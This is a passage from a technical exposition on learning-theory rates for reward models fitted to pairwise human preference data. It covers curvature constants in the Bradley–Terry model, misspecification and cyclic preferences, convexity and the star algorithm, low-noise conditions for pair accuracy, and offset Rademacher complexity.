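Start with a single comparison. As a function of g, the loss log(1 + e^(−yg)) has slope −yσ(−yg) and second derivative σ′(g) = σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), whichever label the person gave. This second derivative is ¼ at g = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides, so it is at least σ′(M) when |g| ≤ M. Taylor's theorem gives

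ℓ(g) − ℓ(g°) ≥ ℓ′(g°)(g − g°) + (σ′(M)/2)(g − g°)².

Averaging over comparisons and labels turns the left-hand side into the excess risk. The bound then follows if the average of the slope term ℓ′(g°)(g − g°) is nonnegative. There are two common reasons it might be negative.

If the problem is well specified, the slope averages to zero on every comparison. The average over the two labels is σ(g°) − η, where η is the true probability that a beats a′, and σ(g°) = η because g° produces the true probabilities.

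If G is convex, the segment from g° to g lies in G. Since g° has the lowest risk in G, the risk cannot fall as we move from g° toward g. The derivative of the risk at g° in this direction, which is the average of ℓ′(g°)(g − g°), is therefore at least zero. Van der Laan uses this argument for any strongly convex risk. Linear rewards with a bounded weight vector form a convex class, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not. Other tools are needed when a non-convex class does not contain the true preferences.

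In both cases,

excess risk ≥ (σ′(M)/2)·P(g − g°)²,

so B = 2/σ′(M) = 4 + 2e^M + 2e^(−M). This is about 10 at M = 1 and 19 at M = 2, but 811 at M = 6 and 44,000 at M = 10.

*Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) does the same calculation for the well-specified case, writing the excess risk on one comparison as the gap between log(1 + e^w) and its tangent at the true log-odds. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) defines the corresponding curvature constant for other comparison models, including models that allow ties and Thurstone's model, which replaces σ with the normal distribution function.

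### A constant that grows only linearly

Part of this exponential growth comes from the proof, which combines the steepest possible slope, 1, with the smallest possible curvature, σ′(M), as if both occurred on the same comparisons. When the labels follow the model, the slope is steep only if the label is unlikely. At g° = 10 the unlikely label has slope close to 1 but occurs once in 22,000 comparisons, and on all the others the slope is about 0.00005.

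The variance of the slope at g° equals the curvature there, σ′(g°) (in statistics, both are the Fisher information). For g close to g°, the variance of the loss difference is therefore about σ′(g°)(g − g°)² and the excess risk is about half that, so the ratio of variance to excess risk is about 2 for every M.

A similar bound holds for candidates at any distance. Let p* and p be the probabilities that g° and g assign to the observed label, and let u = log(p*/p) = ℓ(g) − ℓ(g°) be the loss difference. If the problem is well specified, the bound follows in three steps.

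1. Averaged over the two labels, e^(−u) = p/p* equals 1, because the candidate's two probabilities sum to 1. Hence the average of e^(−u) − 1 + u is the average of u, which is the KL divergence, and so the excess risk.
2. Since both reward differences lie between −M and M, u lies between −M and M too.
3. For every u ≤ M, u² ≤ (2 + M)(e^(−u) − 1 + u).

To prove the inequality in step 3, we write (e^(−u) − 1 + u)/u² as the integral of (1 − s)e^(−su) over s from 0 to 1. This integral decreases as u grows, so it is enough to check u = M, where the inequality becomes M − 2 + (M + 2)e^(−M) ≥ 0. The left-hand side is 0 at M = 0, and its derivative, 1 − (M + 1)e^(−M), is never negative.

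Averaging over all comparisons gives

E[(log p*/p)²] ≤ (2 + M)·KL.

The second moment is at least the variance, so the loss differences satisfy the variance condition with constant 2 + M.

| M | Largest preference probability | B for the squared reward difference, 2/σ′(M) | Constant for the excess log loss, 2 + M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 19 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 811 | 8 |
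| 10 | 0.99995 | 44,000 | 12 |

With M = 10, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and K close to 1, reducing B from 44,000 to 12 lowers the failure-probability term in Theorem 3.3 from about 340 to 0.16. Using the smaller constant requires measuring the radius of the local ball by the second moment of the loss difference instead of by P(g − g°)². Corollary 5.3 then no longer applies, because its ball contains reward differences, so one has to bound the local complexity of the losses themselves.

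Vijaykumar (2021), in *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation*, proves an inequality closely related to the one in step 3. If both probabilities are at least δ, its constant is the larger of 4 and 2 log(1/δ). The resulting risk bounds depend on the steepest slope of the loss only through covering numbers, so the dependence is only logarithmic for small classes. Vijaykumar calls this an exponential improvement for the log loss.

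The variance condition can hold without the hard limit M. Kaji (2026), in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm*, shows that the second moment of log(p*/p) is at most a constant times the squared Hellinger distance exactly when the contribution from records with p*/p above 4 is also bounded this way. On these records, the candidate gives the observed label less than a quarter of its true probability. The squared Hellinger distance is never larger than the KL divergence, so this bound implies the variance condition. But Theorem 3.3 still requires bounded functions, so this result helps only with a version of the theorem for unbounded losses.

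### What misspecification does to the smaller constant

Step 1 assumed that the labels follow p*. If the class is convex but no reward in it produces the true probabilities, B = 2/σ′(M), which grows exponentially in M, still holds, but B = 2 + M may not. Vijaykumar cites a result of Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014) that in logistic regression, a method that always returns a member of the class cannot in general have a fast rate without exponential dependence on the norm of the predictor.

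A method that is allowed to return a predictor outside the class can avoid this. Audibert's star algorithm first finds the empirical risk minimiser, then searches all mixtures of that minimiser with one other candidate and returns the mixture with the lowest average loss. For logistic regression, Vijaykumar mixes the predicted probabilities and obtains an excess risk of order (number of parameters)/n, up to factors logarithmic in n and in the norm. Vijaykumar's paper gives no polynomial-time guarantee for the procedure.

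A further difficulty for reward models is that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one reward gives three responses the scores 4, 2 and 0, and another gives all three the same score. Averaging their preference probabilities gives log-odds of 0.80 for the first response over the second and for the second over the third. A single reward would then have log-odds of 1.60 for the first over the third, but the mixture has 1.05. The mixture can predict preferences well, but it provides no score that a policy could be trained to maximise.

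### Why the exponential cost returns for rewards

Log loss measures errors in probabilities, and when a probability is near 0 or 1, a large change in the reward barely changes it. Suppose g° = 10 on every comparison and a candidate has g = 8. The reward difference is wrong by 2 everywhere, yet the excess risk is only 0.0002. The ratio of squared error to excess risk is 20,000, so no proof can reduce B much below the table's 44,000 here.

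The labels carry little information about such an error. The true model predicts one dissenting label in 22,000, and the candidate predicts one in 3,000. Among 10,000 comparisons, the expected number of dissenting labels is therefore 0.5 under the true model and 3.4 under the candidate.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that language-model data often contain pairs in which one response beats the other almost every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model this implies a very large reward range, and bounds with a factor exponential in that range become vacuous. The paper gives an algorithm whose bound avoids this factor, which earlier researchers had conjectured might be unavoidable when the learner collects comparisons as it trains. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026),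 one line of work avoids the factor by optimising preference regret instead of reward regret.

Choosing which pairs to compare can also keep 1/σ′ small. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the largest value of 1/σ′ can exceed 22,028, its value at a reward difference of 10. The paper's algorithm gradually restricts its queries to pairs that people prefer almost equally, where 1/σ′ is close to 4.

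### Self-concordance

Even with a fixed dataset, the analysis can avoid using the loss's smallest curvature for every comparison if the loss is self-concordant, meaning that its curvature can change only so quickly. In the standard definition, which Vijaykumar uses, the third derivative is at most twice the second derivative raised to the power 3/2. The logistic loss violates this once |g| exceeds about 1.8, but it satisfies a variant in which the third derivative is never larger than the second.

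It follows that moving a distance t away from g° can shrink the curvature by a factor of e^(−t) at most. Integrating the curvature twice bounds the gap between the loss and its tangent at g° from below by σ′(g°)(e^(−t) − 1 + t), with t = |g − g°|. By the inequality in step 3, with M = u = t, this is at least σ′(g°)t²/(2 + t). For a convex or well-specified class,

excess risk ≥ P[σ′(g°)(g − g°)²/(2 + |g − g°|)].

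The bound now uses the curvature at each comparison's own best reward difference, g°. Suppose M = 10 and 90% of comparisons have |g°| ≤ 2. On those comparisons, σ′(g°) is at least 0.105 and |g − g°| is at most 12, so their contribution to the squared error is at most 14/0.105 ≈ 133 times the excess risk. The curvature argument with σ′(M) gives a factor of 44,000 for the same comparisons. The reward differences for the other 10% may remain poorly determined.

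*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses local curvature for linear rewards with d features. The paper defines κ as the largest possible value of 1/σ′. If the weight vector has length at most W and the features have length at most D, κ is at most 2 + exp(2WD) + exp(−2WD). Earlier bounds on the error of maximum likelihood grow like κ√d when the error is measured in a norm based on the covariance V of the feature differences.

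Li and colleagues instead fit the weights by online mirror descent, which updates them one comparison at a time. They measure the error with a matrix H that weights each comparison by σ′ at the current estimate. Their bound is then of order √d with no explicit κ, though some dependence on κ remains in H. Because H is at least V/κ, translating the bound back to the norm based on V can introduce a factor of √κ. In the worst case the dependence improves from κ to √κ, and the improvement is larger when most comparisons are close.

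### Clipping rewards

A developer can also make M small by clipping each score to the interval from −M/2 to M/2. This guarantees |g| ≤ M. It also keeps g a difference of two rewards, whereas clipping g directly would not.

Clipping introduces an error that does not shrink with more data. If people prefer one response with probability 0.999, the true reward difference is 6.9. With M = 2, the model can assign that response a probability of at most 0.88, which adds at least 0.12 to the expected loss on every such comparison. With M = 4, the added loss falls to 0.014, but B rises from 19 to 113. Clipping can also make a convex class non-convex, since the average of two clipped linear rewards is generally not a clipped linear reward. In that case, the lower bound on excess risk requires a well-specified class, so the true reward differences must lie within the clipped range.

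A gentler alternative is to mix a small constant δ into the predicted probabilities, which caps the loss at about log(1/δ). Vijaykumar uses a lemma of Foster and colleagues (2018) showing that this adds at most 2δ to the excess risk. With n = 10,000 and δ = 1/n, the added risk is at most 0.0002 and the loss is capped near 9.2. The bound for the star algorithm depends on δ only through logarithms, so the cap can increase with n and the fast rate still holds.

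### Squared loss on graded labels

Some datasets record how much better the preferred response is, not only which one it is. Let y now be such a grade, scaled to lie in a bounded interval, and fit g with the squared loss (y − g)². Write m for the average grade that people would give to a comparison. Expanding the square gives

excess risk = P(g − g°)² − 2P[(g − g°)(m − g°)].

In van der Laan's derivation, g° is the projection of m onto the convex class G, so P[(g − g°)(m − g°)] is at most zero. The excess risk is therefore at least P(g − g°)², so B is 1 for every range of rewards, even if no reward in the class produces the average grades.

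The slope of the loss still depends on the scale. Bartlett and colleagues give L = 2 and B = 1 when |g − y| ≤ 1. Because the variance is at most L² times the squared distance, the constant that Theorem 3.3 needs is L²B = 4. (Corollary 5.3 as printed uses B in its place, which makes no difference for the logistic loss, where L = 1.)

Graded labels avoid the exponential constant because the grade measures the size of the difference. But the grades must add up like differences. If people grade a over b at 0.6 and b over c at 0.6, a reward model that matches both grades must predict 1.2 for a over c, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. Convexity keeps the fast rate in that case, but g° may be far from the average grades.

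Applying squared loss to ordinary labels of +1 and −1 creates the same problem. The average label is then 2η − 1. For true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, it is 0.76 for each neighbouring pair and 0.96 for the outer pair, but differences of rewards would have to add up to 1.52. Applying squared loss to the probability σ(g) instead gives a constant of 4 at every M if the class is well specified. But converting an error in probability into an error in reward introduces a factor of up to 1/σ′(M)². At M = 10 this is almost 500 million, much worse than for the log loss.

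### Pair accuracy and the low-noise conditions

Developers often judge a reward model by its pair accuracy. The corresponding 0–1 loss is 1 if the sign of g disagrees with the label and 0 otherwise. This loss is flat except for a jump at g = 0, so it has no curvature to use in checking the variance condition.

Assume that some candidate orders every pair as the majority of people would, and call the quantity |2η − 1| the margin of the comparison. It is 0 for a coin flip and 1 if everyone agrees. Another candidate g loses accuracy only on the pairs that it orders differently from the majority, and on such a pair its expected extra loss equals the margin. Hence

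excess risk = E[margin × 1{g disagrees with the majority}].

The loss difference is nonzero only on pairs where the two rewards disagree, and there it is +1 or −1, so its variance is at most the probability of disagreement. If disagreements fall mainly on pairs with tiny margins, this probability can be large while the excess risk is close to zero. This happened with the two length rewards when η was close to one half.

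Massart's low-noise condition rules this out by requiring every margin to be at least some h > 0. The probability of disagreement is then at most the excess risk divided by h, which is the variance condition with constant 1/h. If at least 60% of people agree on every pair, h = 0.2 and the constant is 5. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this inverse of the smallest margin as the usual conservative choice.

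Mammen and Tsybakov's condition allows small margins but limits how common they are. In one parametrisation, there are constants C and α between 0 and 1 such that, for every t > 0,

Pr(margin ≤ t) ≤ C·t^(α/(1−α)).

To bound the variance with the margin condition, we split the disagreements at a margin of t. Those with smaller margins have probability at most C·t^(α/(1−α)), and those with larger margins have probability at most E/t, where E is the excess risk. Choosing t = E^(1−α) makes these bounds C·E^α and E^α, so the variance is at most (C + 1)E^α.

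The earlier heuristic E ≤ v/√n, with v² of order E^α, now gives

E of order n^(−1/(2−α)).

With α = 0, the condition imposes no restriction and the rate is 1/√n. With α = ½, the probability of a margin below t is proportional to t, as happens when η has a bounded density near one half, and the rate is n^(−2/3). As α approaches 1, the probability of a small margin approaches zero and the rate approaches 1/n. These exponents hold up to logarithmic factors for finite classes and others of similarly low complexity, while richer classes have slower rates.

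Luo and colleagues adapt the condition to reward modelling with the same exponent α/(1−α). Their version covers only pairs that contain the best response to a prompt, and it measures how often a rival comes close to that response across prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of t moves the preference probability at most t/4 away from one half, so the assumption about labels also limits how often the reward gap is small. Luo and colleagues use their condition to bound the regret of the resulting policy, not pair accuracy.

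### Whether low noise is necessary

A single finite class can satisfy the variance condition without low noise. Suppose every other candidate's risk is at least Δ above that of the best one. The square of a 0–1 loss difference is at most 1, so the variance of the difference is at most E/Δ, where E is the excess risk. The condition therefore holds with constant 1/Δ, even if the labels on many pairs are random. With the two length rewards and η = 0.55, Δ is 0.10 and the constant is 10. The argument is weaker for larger classes because Δ shrinks as candidates are added, and is usually zero for a continuous family of rewards.

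Multi-group learning is a harder problem, in which one predictor must do well on many overlapping groups of inputs at once. For example, a reward model might have to be accurate separately for coding, medical and creative prompts. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, show that an average gap is not enough in this setting. They prove the 1/n rate for each group that satisfies a Bernstein-type condition. The condition holds if the margin is bounded away from zero on the group and some candidate predicts the majority label everywhere in it. It also holds if there is a risk gap on each subset of the group whose inputs share the same group memberships.

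Their lower bounds show that if the gap holds only on average over the whole group, every learner may be limited to 1/√n. The condition therefore cannot be relaxed in this way, though this does not prove that every fast rate requires it. Sun and colleagues also obtain rates between 1/√n and 1/n under relaxed conditions of the Mammen–Tsybakov type. Their predictor needs no advance knowledge of which groups have low noise, but it is a random mixture of candidates, so it has the same drawback for policy training as the star algorithm.

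Zhang and colleagues keep the condition but reduce the effect of the smallest-margin pairs on the error bound. They estimate the margin at each input, then minimise an error weighted by that estimate. Standard empirical risk minimisation has an error bound proportional to 1/γ everywhere, where γ is the smallest margin. The weighted version has a bound proportional to 1/c on the region where margins exceed c. If the closest pairs split 51 to 49, so that γ = 0.02, and c = 0.5, the bound on the clear pairs is 25 times smaller. A matching lower bound shows that the unweighted method's actual error can be larger on those pairs. The experiments use synthetic data, so the size of the gain on human preferences is unknown.

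### How failure shows in preference data

The two kinds of failure occur at opposite ends of the scale. The next table gives the constants for reward error (for candidates near g°) and for pair accuracy when every comparison has the same majority probability.

| Majority probability | Reward error, 2/(η(1 − η)) | Pair accuracy, 1/(2η − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 8 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 8.3 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 1.25 |
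| 0.99 | 202 | 1.02 |
| 0.999 | 2,002 | 1.002 |

When labels are nearly unanimous, the estimated reward difference may therefore be far from the true one. If 1,000 independent labels on the same kind of pair all agree, the true preference probability is above 0.997 with 95% confidence, so the reward difference is at least 5.8. The labels give no upper limit, and differences of 7 and 15 would both fit them well.

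Rewards that keep growing during training are a related sign. When all the labels for some kind of comparison agree, raising g always lowers the training loss, so g keeps growing until clipping, regularisation or early stopping stops it. Moving from g = 6 to g = 10 lowers the loss on an agreeing label by only 0.0024, but increases B by a factor of 54. Tracking the upper quantiles of |g| and the loss on held-out comparisons helps detect this. If the quantiles rise while the loss stays flat, the model is using a part of the range of g that the labels can't determine.

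Pair accuracy is a problem when the data contain many coin-flip pairs, where people are equally likely to prefer either response. One label per pair is not enough to identify these pairs directly, and a fitted probability near one half may mean only that the model lacks a relevant feature. Repeated labels are more informative, because five independent people split three to two on 62% of coin-flip pairs but on only 8% of pairs where the majority probability is 0.9.

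Dropping the pairs with η near 0.5 would improve the constant for pair accuracy, but it would remove the comparisons that are most informative about the size of reward differences. One comparison at η = 0.5 carries about as much Fisher information about the reward difference as 25 comparisons at η = 0.99.

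## When no candidate reward fits the preferences

Fitting returns a reward even when no candidate produces the true preference probabilities. The reward it returns depends on how often people compared each pair. The shape of the candidate class mostly determines whether the excess risk can still fall like 1/n.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

The risk is, up to a constant, an average KL divergence from the true preference probability η, so minimising the risk selects the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that this average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, regardless of which response won.

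A Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement about a single pair. If 70% of people prefer a to b, a reward difference of about 0.85 reproduces the split. But sometimes no reward function can match the splits on several pairs at once. Suppose one third of people rank three responses a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every pair. Its KL divergence from the true preferences is 0.057 per comparison, and more data can't reduce it.

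Now suppose that preferences stay the same and only the mix of pairs changes, so that 10% of the comparisons are between c and a, and each of the other two pairs makes up 45%. The best reward differences become 0.37 for a over b and 0.37 for b over c. They add up to 0.73, so the model predicts that 68% of people prefer a to c, although two thirds prefer c to a.

This follows from the derivative of the risk. If the reward can take any value on each response, the derivative with respect to s(x,a) is proportional to the average of σ(g) − η over the comparisons that involve a, so this average is zero at the minimum. The fitted reward therefore reproduces each response's overall win rate in the data, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular response. When every pair of responses to a prompt is compared equally often, the fitted rewards rank the responses by average win rate.

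Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection on synthetic data with two-layer networks. They perturbed a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no reward could represent them, without changing the closest Bradley–Terry model. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the root-mean-square error relative to that model's reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on scores between −1 and 1. On the unperturbed data it fell from 0.24 to 0.10. At the largest sample, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.066 with the perturbation and 0.028 without it. The experiment is good evidence that the fit approaches the closest model's reward, but not that it does so at a fast rate, since the squared reward error fell only about twelvefold while the data grew a thousandfold.

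### Which preferences a reward can represent

A reward can represent the preferences on a prompt exactly when there is a positive function h with

Pr(record shows a over a′) / Pr(record shows a′ over a) = h(x,a)/h(x,a′)

for every pair in the data. The reward is then log h. It follows that the odds around any loop of responses must multiply to 1. In the cyclic example each of the three odds is 2 and the product is 8. Preferences without a cycle can fail too. If 70% of people prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c and 70% prefer a to c, the ranking is consistent, but a Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two pairs predicts 84% for the last.

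Repeated labels let us test the loop condition. If a reward fit the cyclic example, the three log-odds would sum to zero. With 100 independent labels on each pair, they sum to about 2.1, with a standard error of 0.37.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that if, for each prompt, the preferred response is drawn from one distribution p₊ and the rejected response is drawn independently from another distribution p₋, then the Bradley–Terry model holds with reward log(p₊/p₋). A developer can meet this condition by using separate "good" and "bad" generators. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong when someone produced the preferred response by editing the rejected one, since the two are then strongly dependent.

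However, dependence between winner and loser is only weak evidence of a problem. Suppose a developer samples two responses and a person chooses between them exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes. The probability of each record then contains the factor 1/(e^(s(x,a)) + e^(s(x,a′))), which does not split into a part for each response, so winner and loser are generally dependent. The theorem's converse guarantees only that some independent distribution has the same preferences. A test for conditional independence, which the paper suggests for simple settings, could therefore reject data that a reward fits perfectly. The loop condition, by contrast, holds whenever a reward fits the preferences.

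### Why convexity protects the fast rate

The two length rewards, g = +1 and g = −1, show how much excess risk a non-convex class can produce at a realistic sample size. If people prefer the longer response with probability ½ + ε, the loss difference, which equals the label y, has mean 2ε and variance close to 1. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.005, the mean and the standard error of the sample average are both 0.01. The fitted reward is the worse of the two whenever the sample average is negative, which happens about 16% of the time, so the expected excess risk is about 0.0016.

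Now let g take any value in [−1, 1]. The best value is 0.02, and the variance of the fitted value is about 4/n. Since the curvature of the loss near zero is ¼, the expected excess risk is ½ × ¼ × 4/n = 1/(2n), or 0.00005. The lowest expected loss on the interval is 0.693, compared with 0.808 for the better of the two original functions.

The slow rate is the worst case over ε at each sample size. With ε fixed at 0.005 and n = 100,000, the two-function fit selects the worse function in fewer than one in a thousand datasets, and its expected excess risk is below 0.00001. But at ε = 1/(2√n) the expected excess risk is 0.16/√n, so no bound of order 1/n can hold for this class with the same constant for all ε.

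In a convex class, two distant candidates can't both have risk close to the minimum. If two members have root-mean-square distance D, the curvature of the loss puts the risk of their midpoint at least σ′(M)D²/8 below the average of their risks, and a convex class contains that midpoint. In the example, D = 2 and the risk of the midpoint g = 0 is 0.12 below the average of the two risks.

Misspecification does not cause this problem when the class is convex. If 90% of people prefer the longer response, no g in [−1, 1] fits, because the largest probability the model can assign to that preference is 0.73. Yet the fit returns g = 1, the best available value, on practically every dataset.

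Convexity also keeps the target of the fit stable when the data change slightly. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) relies on this stability for a common way of building comparisons. A developer samples N responses, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with one of the others at random. If the judge applies a hidden reward without error or ties, the response with the higher reward wins every comparison. The true probabilities are then 0 and 1, which no finite reward can produce, and in an unbounded class the loss keeps falling as the reward differences grow.

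For a bounded convex class, the paper compares these data with a reference case in which the rejected response is drawn independently from the base model. The reference data satisfy the independence condition. Their exact reward is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability of being the best of N to its probability under the base model, and it ranks responses in the same order as the hidden reward. The argument then has four steps.

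1. The total variation distance between the two data distributions is at most a constant times 1/(N − 1).
2. The loss is bounded, so the risk of every candidate differs between the two distributions by at most a multiple of that distance.
3. The best candidate for the reference data therefore has an excess risk of order 1/(N − 1) on the actual data.
4. In a convex class, the mean squared difference between any candidate and the best one is at most 2/σ′(M) times the candidate's excess risk.

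Step 4 uses the variance condition for convex classes from the previous section, which the paper proves in full by the same Taylor and derivative argument. Under this condition, a small excess risk implies a small distance, so the best candidate rewards for the two kinds of data have a mean squared difference of order 1/(N − 1). If the rejected response is the worst of the N, the bound falls exponentially in N.

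These bounds concern the best candidates in the class. The exact reference reward's differences grow in proportion to N, so a class with a fixed M excludes it once N is large. Step 4 also fails without convexity. In the two-function class, raising η from 0.495 to 0.505 barely changes either risk, but it changes the best candidate from −1 to +1.

### Restoring the fast rate in a non-convex class

The most direct fix is to make the class convex by adding all weighted averages of its members. These averages are also rewards, so they can still score responses. Training only a linear layer with bounded weights on top of a frozen language model gives a convex class from the start. Both papers by Pukdee and colleagues use such linear layers in their experiments on real data. However, the approximation error is larger if the frozen features lack information that the preferences depend on.

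For other classes, the convex hull may be too rich. Vijaykumar notes that when the metric entropy of a class grows like ε^(−q) with q < 2, the entropy of its convex hull can be polynomially larger. The bound then shrinks more slowly, even though the variance condition holds. The convex hull of neural networks is also awkward to use in practice, since its best member may be an average of many networks.

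Audibert's star algorithm adds far less, because it considers only mixtures of the empirical risk minimiser with one other candidate. Mixing the rewards instead of the predicted probabilities gives a weighted average of two rewards, which a developer can use for policy training. But the bound then depends on the curvature σ′(M), so it again depends exponentially on M.

The next table compares bounds for m candidate rewards, ignoring constants and the dependence on M. The bound for the convex hull is relative to the best weighted average, which may be much better than the best candidate.

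| Procedure | What it returns | Order of the bound | m = 1,000, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | one candidate | √(log m/n) | 0.026 |
| Minimisation over the convex hull | an average of up to m candidates | smaller of m/n and √(log m/n) | 0.026 |
| Star algorithm | an average of two candidates | log m/n | 0.0007 |

### Offset Rademacher complexity

The usual proof for the star algorithm replaces the local Rademacher complexity with a different quantity. Start with a convex class. The global derivation used only the fact that the fitted model's average loss is no higher than that of g°. But the curvature argument also applies to the sample, because ĝ minimises the average loss over the records. It gives

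Pₙℓ(g°) − Pₙℓ(ĝ) ≥ c·Pₙ(ĝ − g°)², with c = σ′(M)/2.

Adding this to the derivation of the basic inequality gives

excess risk ≤ (P − Pₙ)(ℓ(ĝ) − ℓ(g°)) − c·Pₙ(ĝ − g°)².

The new negative term grows with the distance from g°, so distant candidates no longer dominate the supremum. For squared loss, Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, apply symmetrisation and contraction to an inequality of this kind and arrive at the offset Rademacher complexity,

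E sup over h { (1/n) Σ [ξᵢh(Zᵢ) − c′h(Zᵢ)²] },

where h ranges over differences between possible outputs and g°, and c′ is a constant proportional to c.

No radius or fixed point appears. If h can be any constant a, the expression in braces is a times the average sign minus c′a². Its maximum over a is the squared average sign divided by 4c′, which has expectation 1/(4c′n). With d linearly independent features, the same calculation gives d/(4c′n), the same d/n rate as the fixed-point method.

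For m functions the bound is log m/(2c′n). To prove it, we multiply the sum for one function by 2c′ and take the exponential. The random signs contribute a factor that averages at most exp(2c′²Σh²), and the negative term contributes a factor of exp(−2c′²Σh²), so the exponential averages at most 1. The exponential of the maximum over m functions therefore averages at most m, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

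The curvature inequality fails in the two-function class. Suppose 4,999 of 10,000 labels favour the longer response. The fitted value is then −1, whose average loss is only 0.0002 lower than that of +1, whereas the inequality requires a gap of 0.39. The star algorithm fixes this by searching all of [−1, 1]. It returns a value near zero, whose average loss on the sample is 0.12 lower than that of +1.

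Liang and colleagues prove that the star algorithm satisfies such an inequality in any class, convex or not, with a constant 1/18 as large as the one for convex classes. Vijaykumar improves the fraction to 1/9 and extends the result to other losses, including the logistic loss. In a convex class, the proof uses the straight line from ĝ to g°, along which the average loss never drops below its value at ĝ. For the star algorithm, at most three line segments with a similar property connect the output to any candidate. The longest has at least a third of the total length, and squaring that third gives the fraction 1/9.

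The first versions of these results bounded the expected excess risk. If a method can return a reward outside the class, its excess risk can be negative. For example, the fit over [−1, 1] has an excess risk of about −0.115 relative to the two original functions. A bound on the expectation can then hide large losses on some datasets, because large gains on others offset them. Kanade and colleagues cite two estimators for linear regression whose excess risk is optimal in expectation but exceeds a fixed constant with constant probability.

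The negative values also explain why the classical theorem does not apply. The variance condition bounds a non-negative distance by a multiple of the excess risk, which is impossible when the excess risk is −0.115. Kanade and colleagues replace it with the offset condition,

Pₙℓ(ĝ) − Pₙℓ(g°) ≤ −γ·Pₙ(ĝ − g°)² + slack,

which constrains only the reward that the method returns. Their theorem bounds the excess risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a multiple of the offset complexity, plus a term of order log(1/δ)/(γn), plus the slack. The proof doesn't need Talagrand's inequality, since the negative squares keep the variance of the supremum below a multiple of its mean.

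For convex classes, the offset approach is no weaker than the fixed-point approach. The paper's offset complexity, which also subtracts the expected square of h, is never larger than the corresponding fixed point for a star-shaped class. If the variance condition holds for every distribution, it also holds for the distribution that puts equal weight on each record, and in that case it is exactly the offset condition for the empirical risk minimiser.

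With m candidates and a suitably curved loss, the theorem gives the star algorithm a rate of order log(m/δ)/n. Kanade and colleagues obtain the same rate for a midpoint estimator, which takes the equal-weight average of the empirical risk minimiser and another candidate whose sample loss is nearly as low. The second candidate is the one that gives the best average. They also point out that Vijaykumar's high-probability bounds use a worst-case form of metric entropy and are suboptimal even for finite classes.

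For neural reward models, the main drawback is computational. The guarantees assume that the developer minimizes the average loss over all networks, first for a single network and then for a mixture, but gradient descent does not ensure this. Scoring a response also requires running two networks instead of one.

### Are neural reward classes nearly well specified?

The relevant comparison is with the best of all possible rewards, not with the true preferences. Without convexity, we therefore can't assume that a large network comes close enough to the true preferences for the well-specified argument to apply.

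Call the reward difference of this best reward ḡ, and suppose that it lies strictly between −M and M. The set of all reward differences allows small changes around ḡ in every direction, so the derivative of the risk there must vanish:

P[(σ(ḡ) − η)h] = 0 for every reward difference h.

If the network class contains ḡ, then g° = ḡ and the slope term from the previous section is zero for every candidate. The variance condition then holds with B = 2/σ′(M), whatever the shape of the class. Cyclic preferences therefore raise the lowest achievable loss but do not by themselves slow convergence to it.

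Suppose instead that the class only comes close to ḡ. Let b be the root-mean-square difference between the probabilities σ(g°) and σ(ḡ), and let D be the distance from a candidate g to g°. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the slope term is at least −bD, so

excess risk ≥ (σ′(M)/2)·D² − bD.

For a class of effective dimension d, the sampling error is of order D√(d/n). Combining the two gives an excess risk of order

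(1/σ′(M))·(d/n + b√(d/n)).

The fast term dominates until n reaches about d/b². With b = 0.05, this is 400 comparisons per effective parameter, and with b = 0.01 it is 10,000. In the two-function example, b is 0.23, so the slow term dominates after about 20 comparisons.

It is therefore reasonable to treat a neural class as nearly well specified at moderate sample sizes if the network approximates the best reward to within a few percentage points. The training loss is not enough to determine b, because it also includes label randomness and the part of the preferences that no reward can represent. A partial check is to train two networks to similar held-out loss and average their scores. If the average keeps beating both networks by a clear margin as the data grow, the class is missing rewards that would fit better. The check is less informative at a single sample size, since averaging also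 reduces sampling noise.

### Models that allow cycles

A general preference model does not use a reward. It predicts the log-odds f(x,a,a′) of each pair directly and requires only that f changes sign when the two responses are swapped. The set of all such functions with |f| ≤ M is convex and contains the true log-odds whenever they lie within that bound. The model is then well specified and keeps the fast rate, but the set is much larger than a set of reward differences.

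*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares error bounds for a general preference model and a reward model in a toy example with one prompt, K responses and the same number of labels on every pair. The true preference probability is ½ plus a difference of rewards, so a reward model can represent it exactly. The general model estimates each pair from its own labels, while the reward model estimates each response's reward by averaging over all K − 1 pairs that include it. With K = 100, 100 labels per pair and failure probability δ = 0.05, the bound on the largest error in any preference probability is 0.25 for the general model and 0.04 for the reward model. For large K, the ratio of the general model's bound to the reward model's is of order √K.

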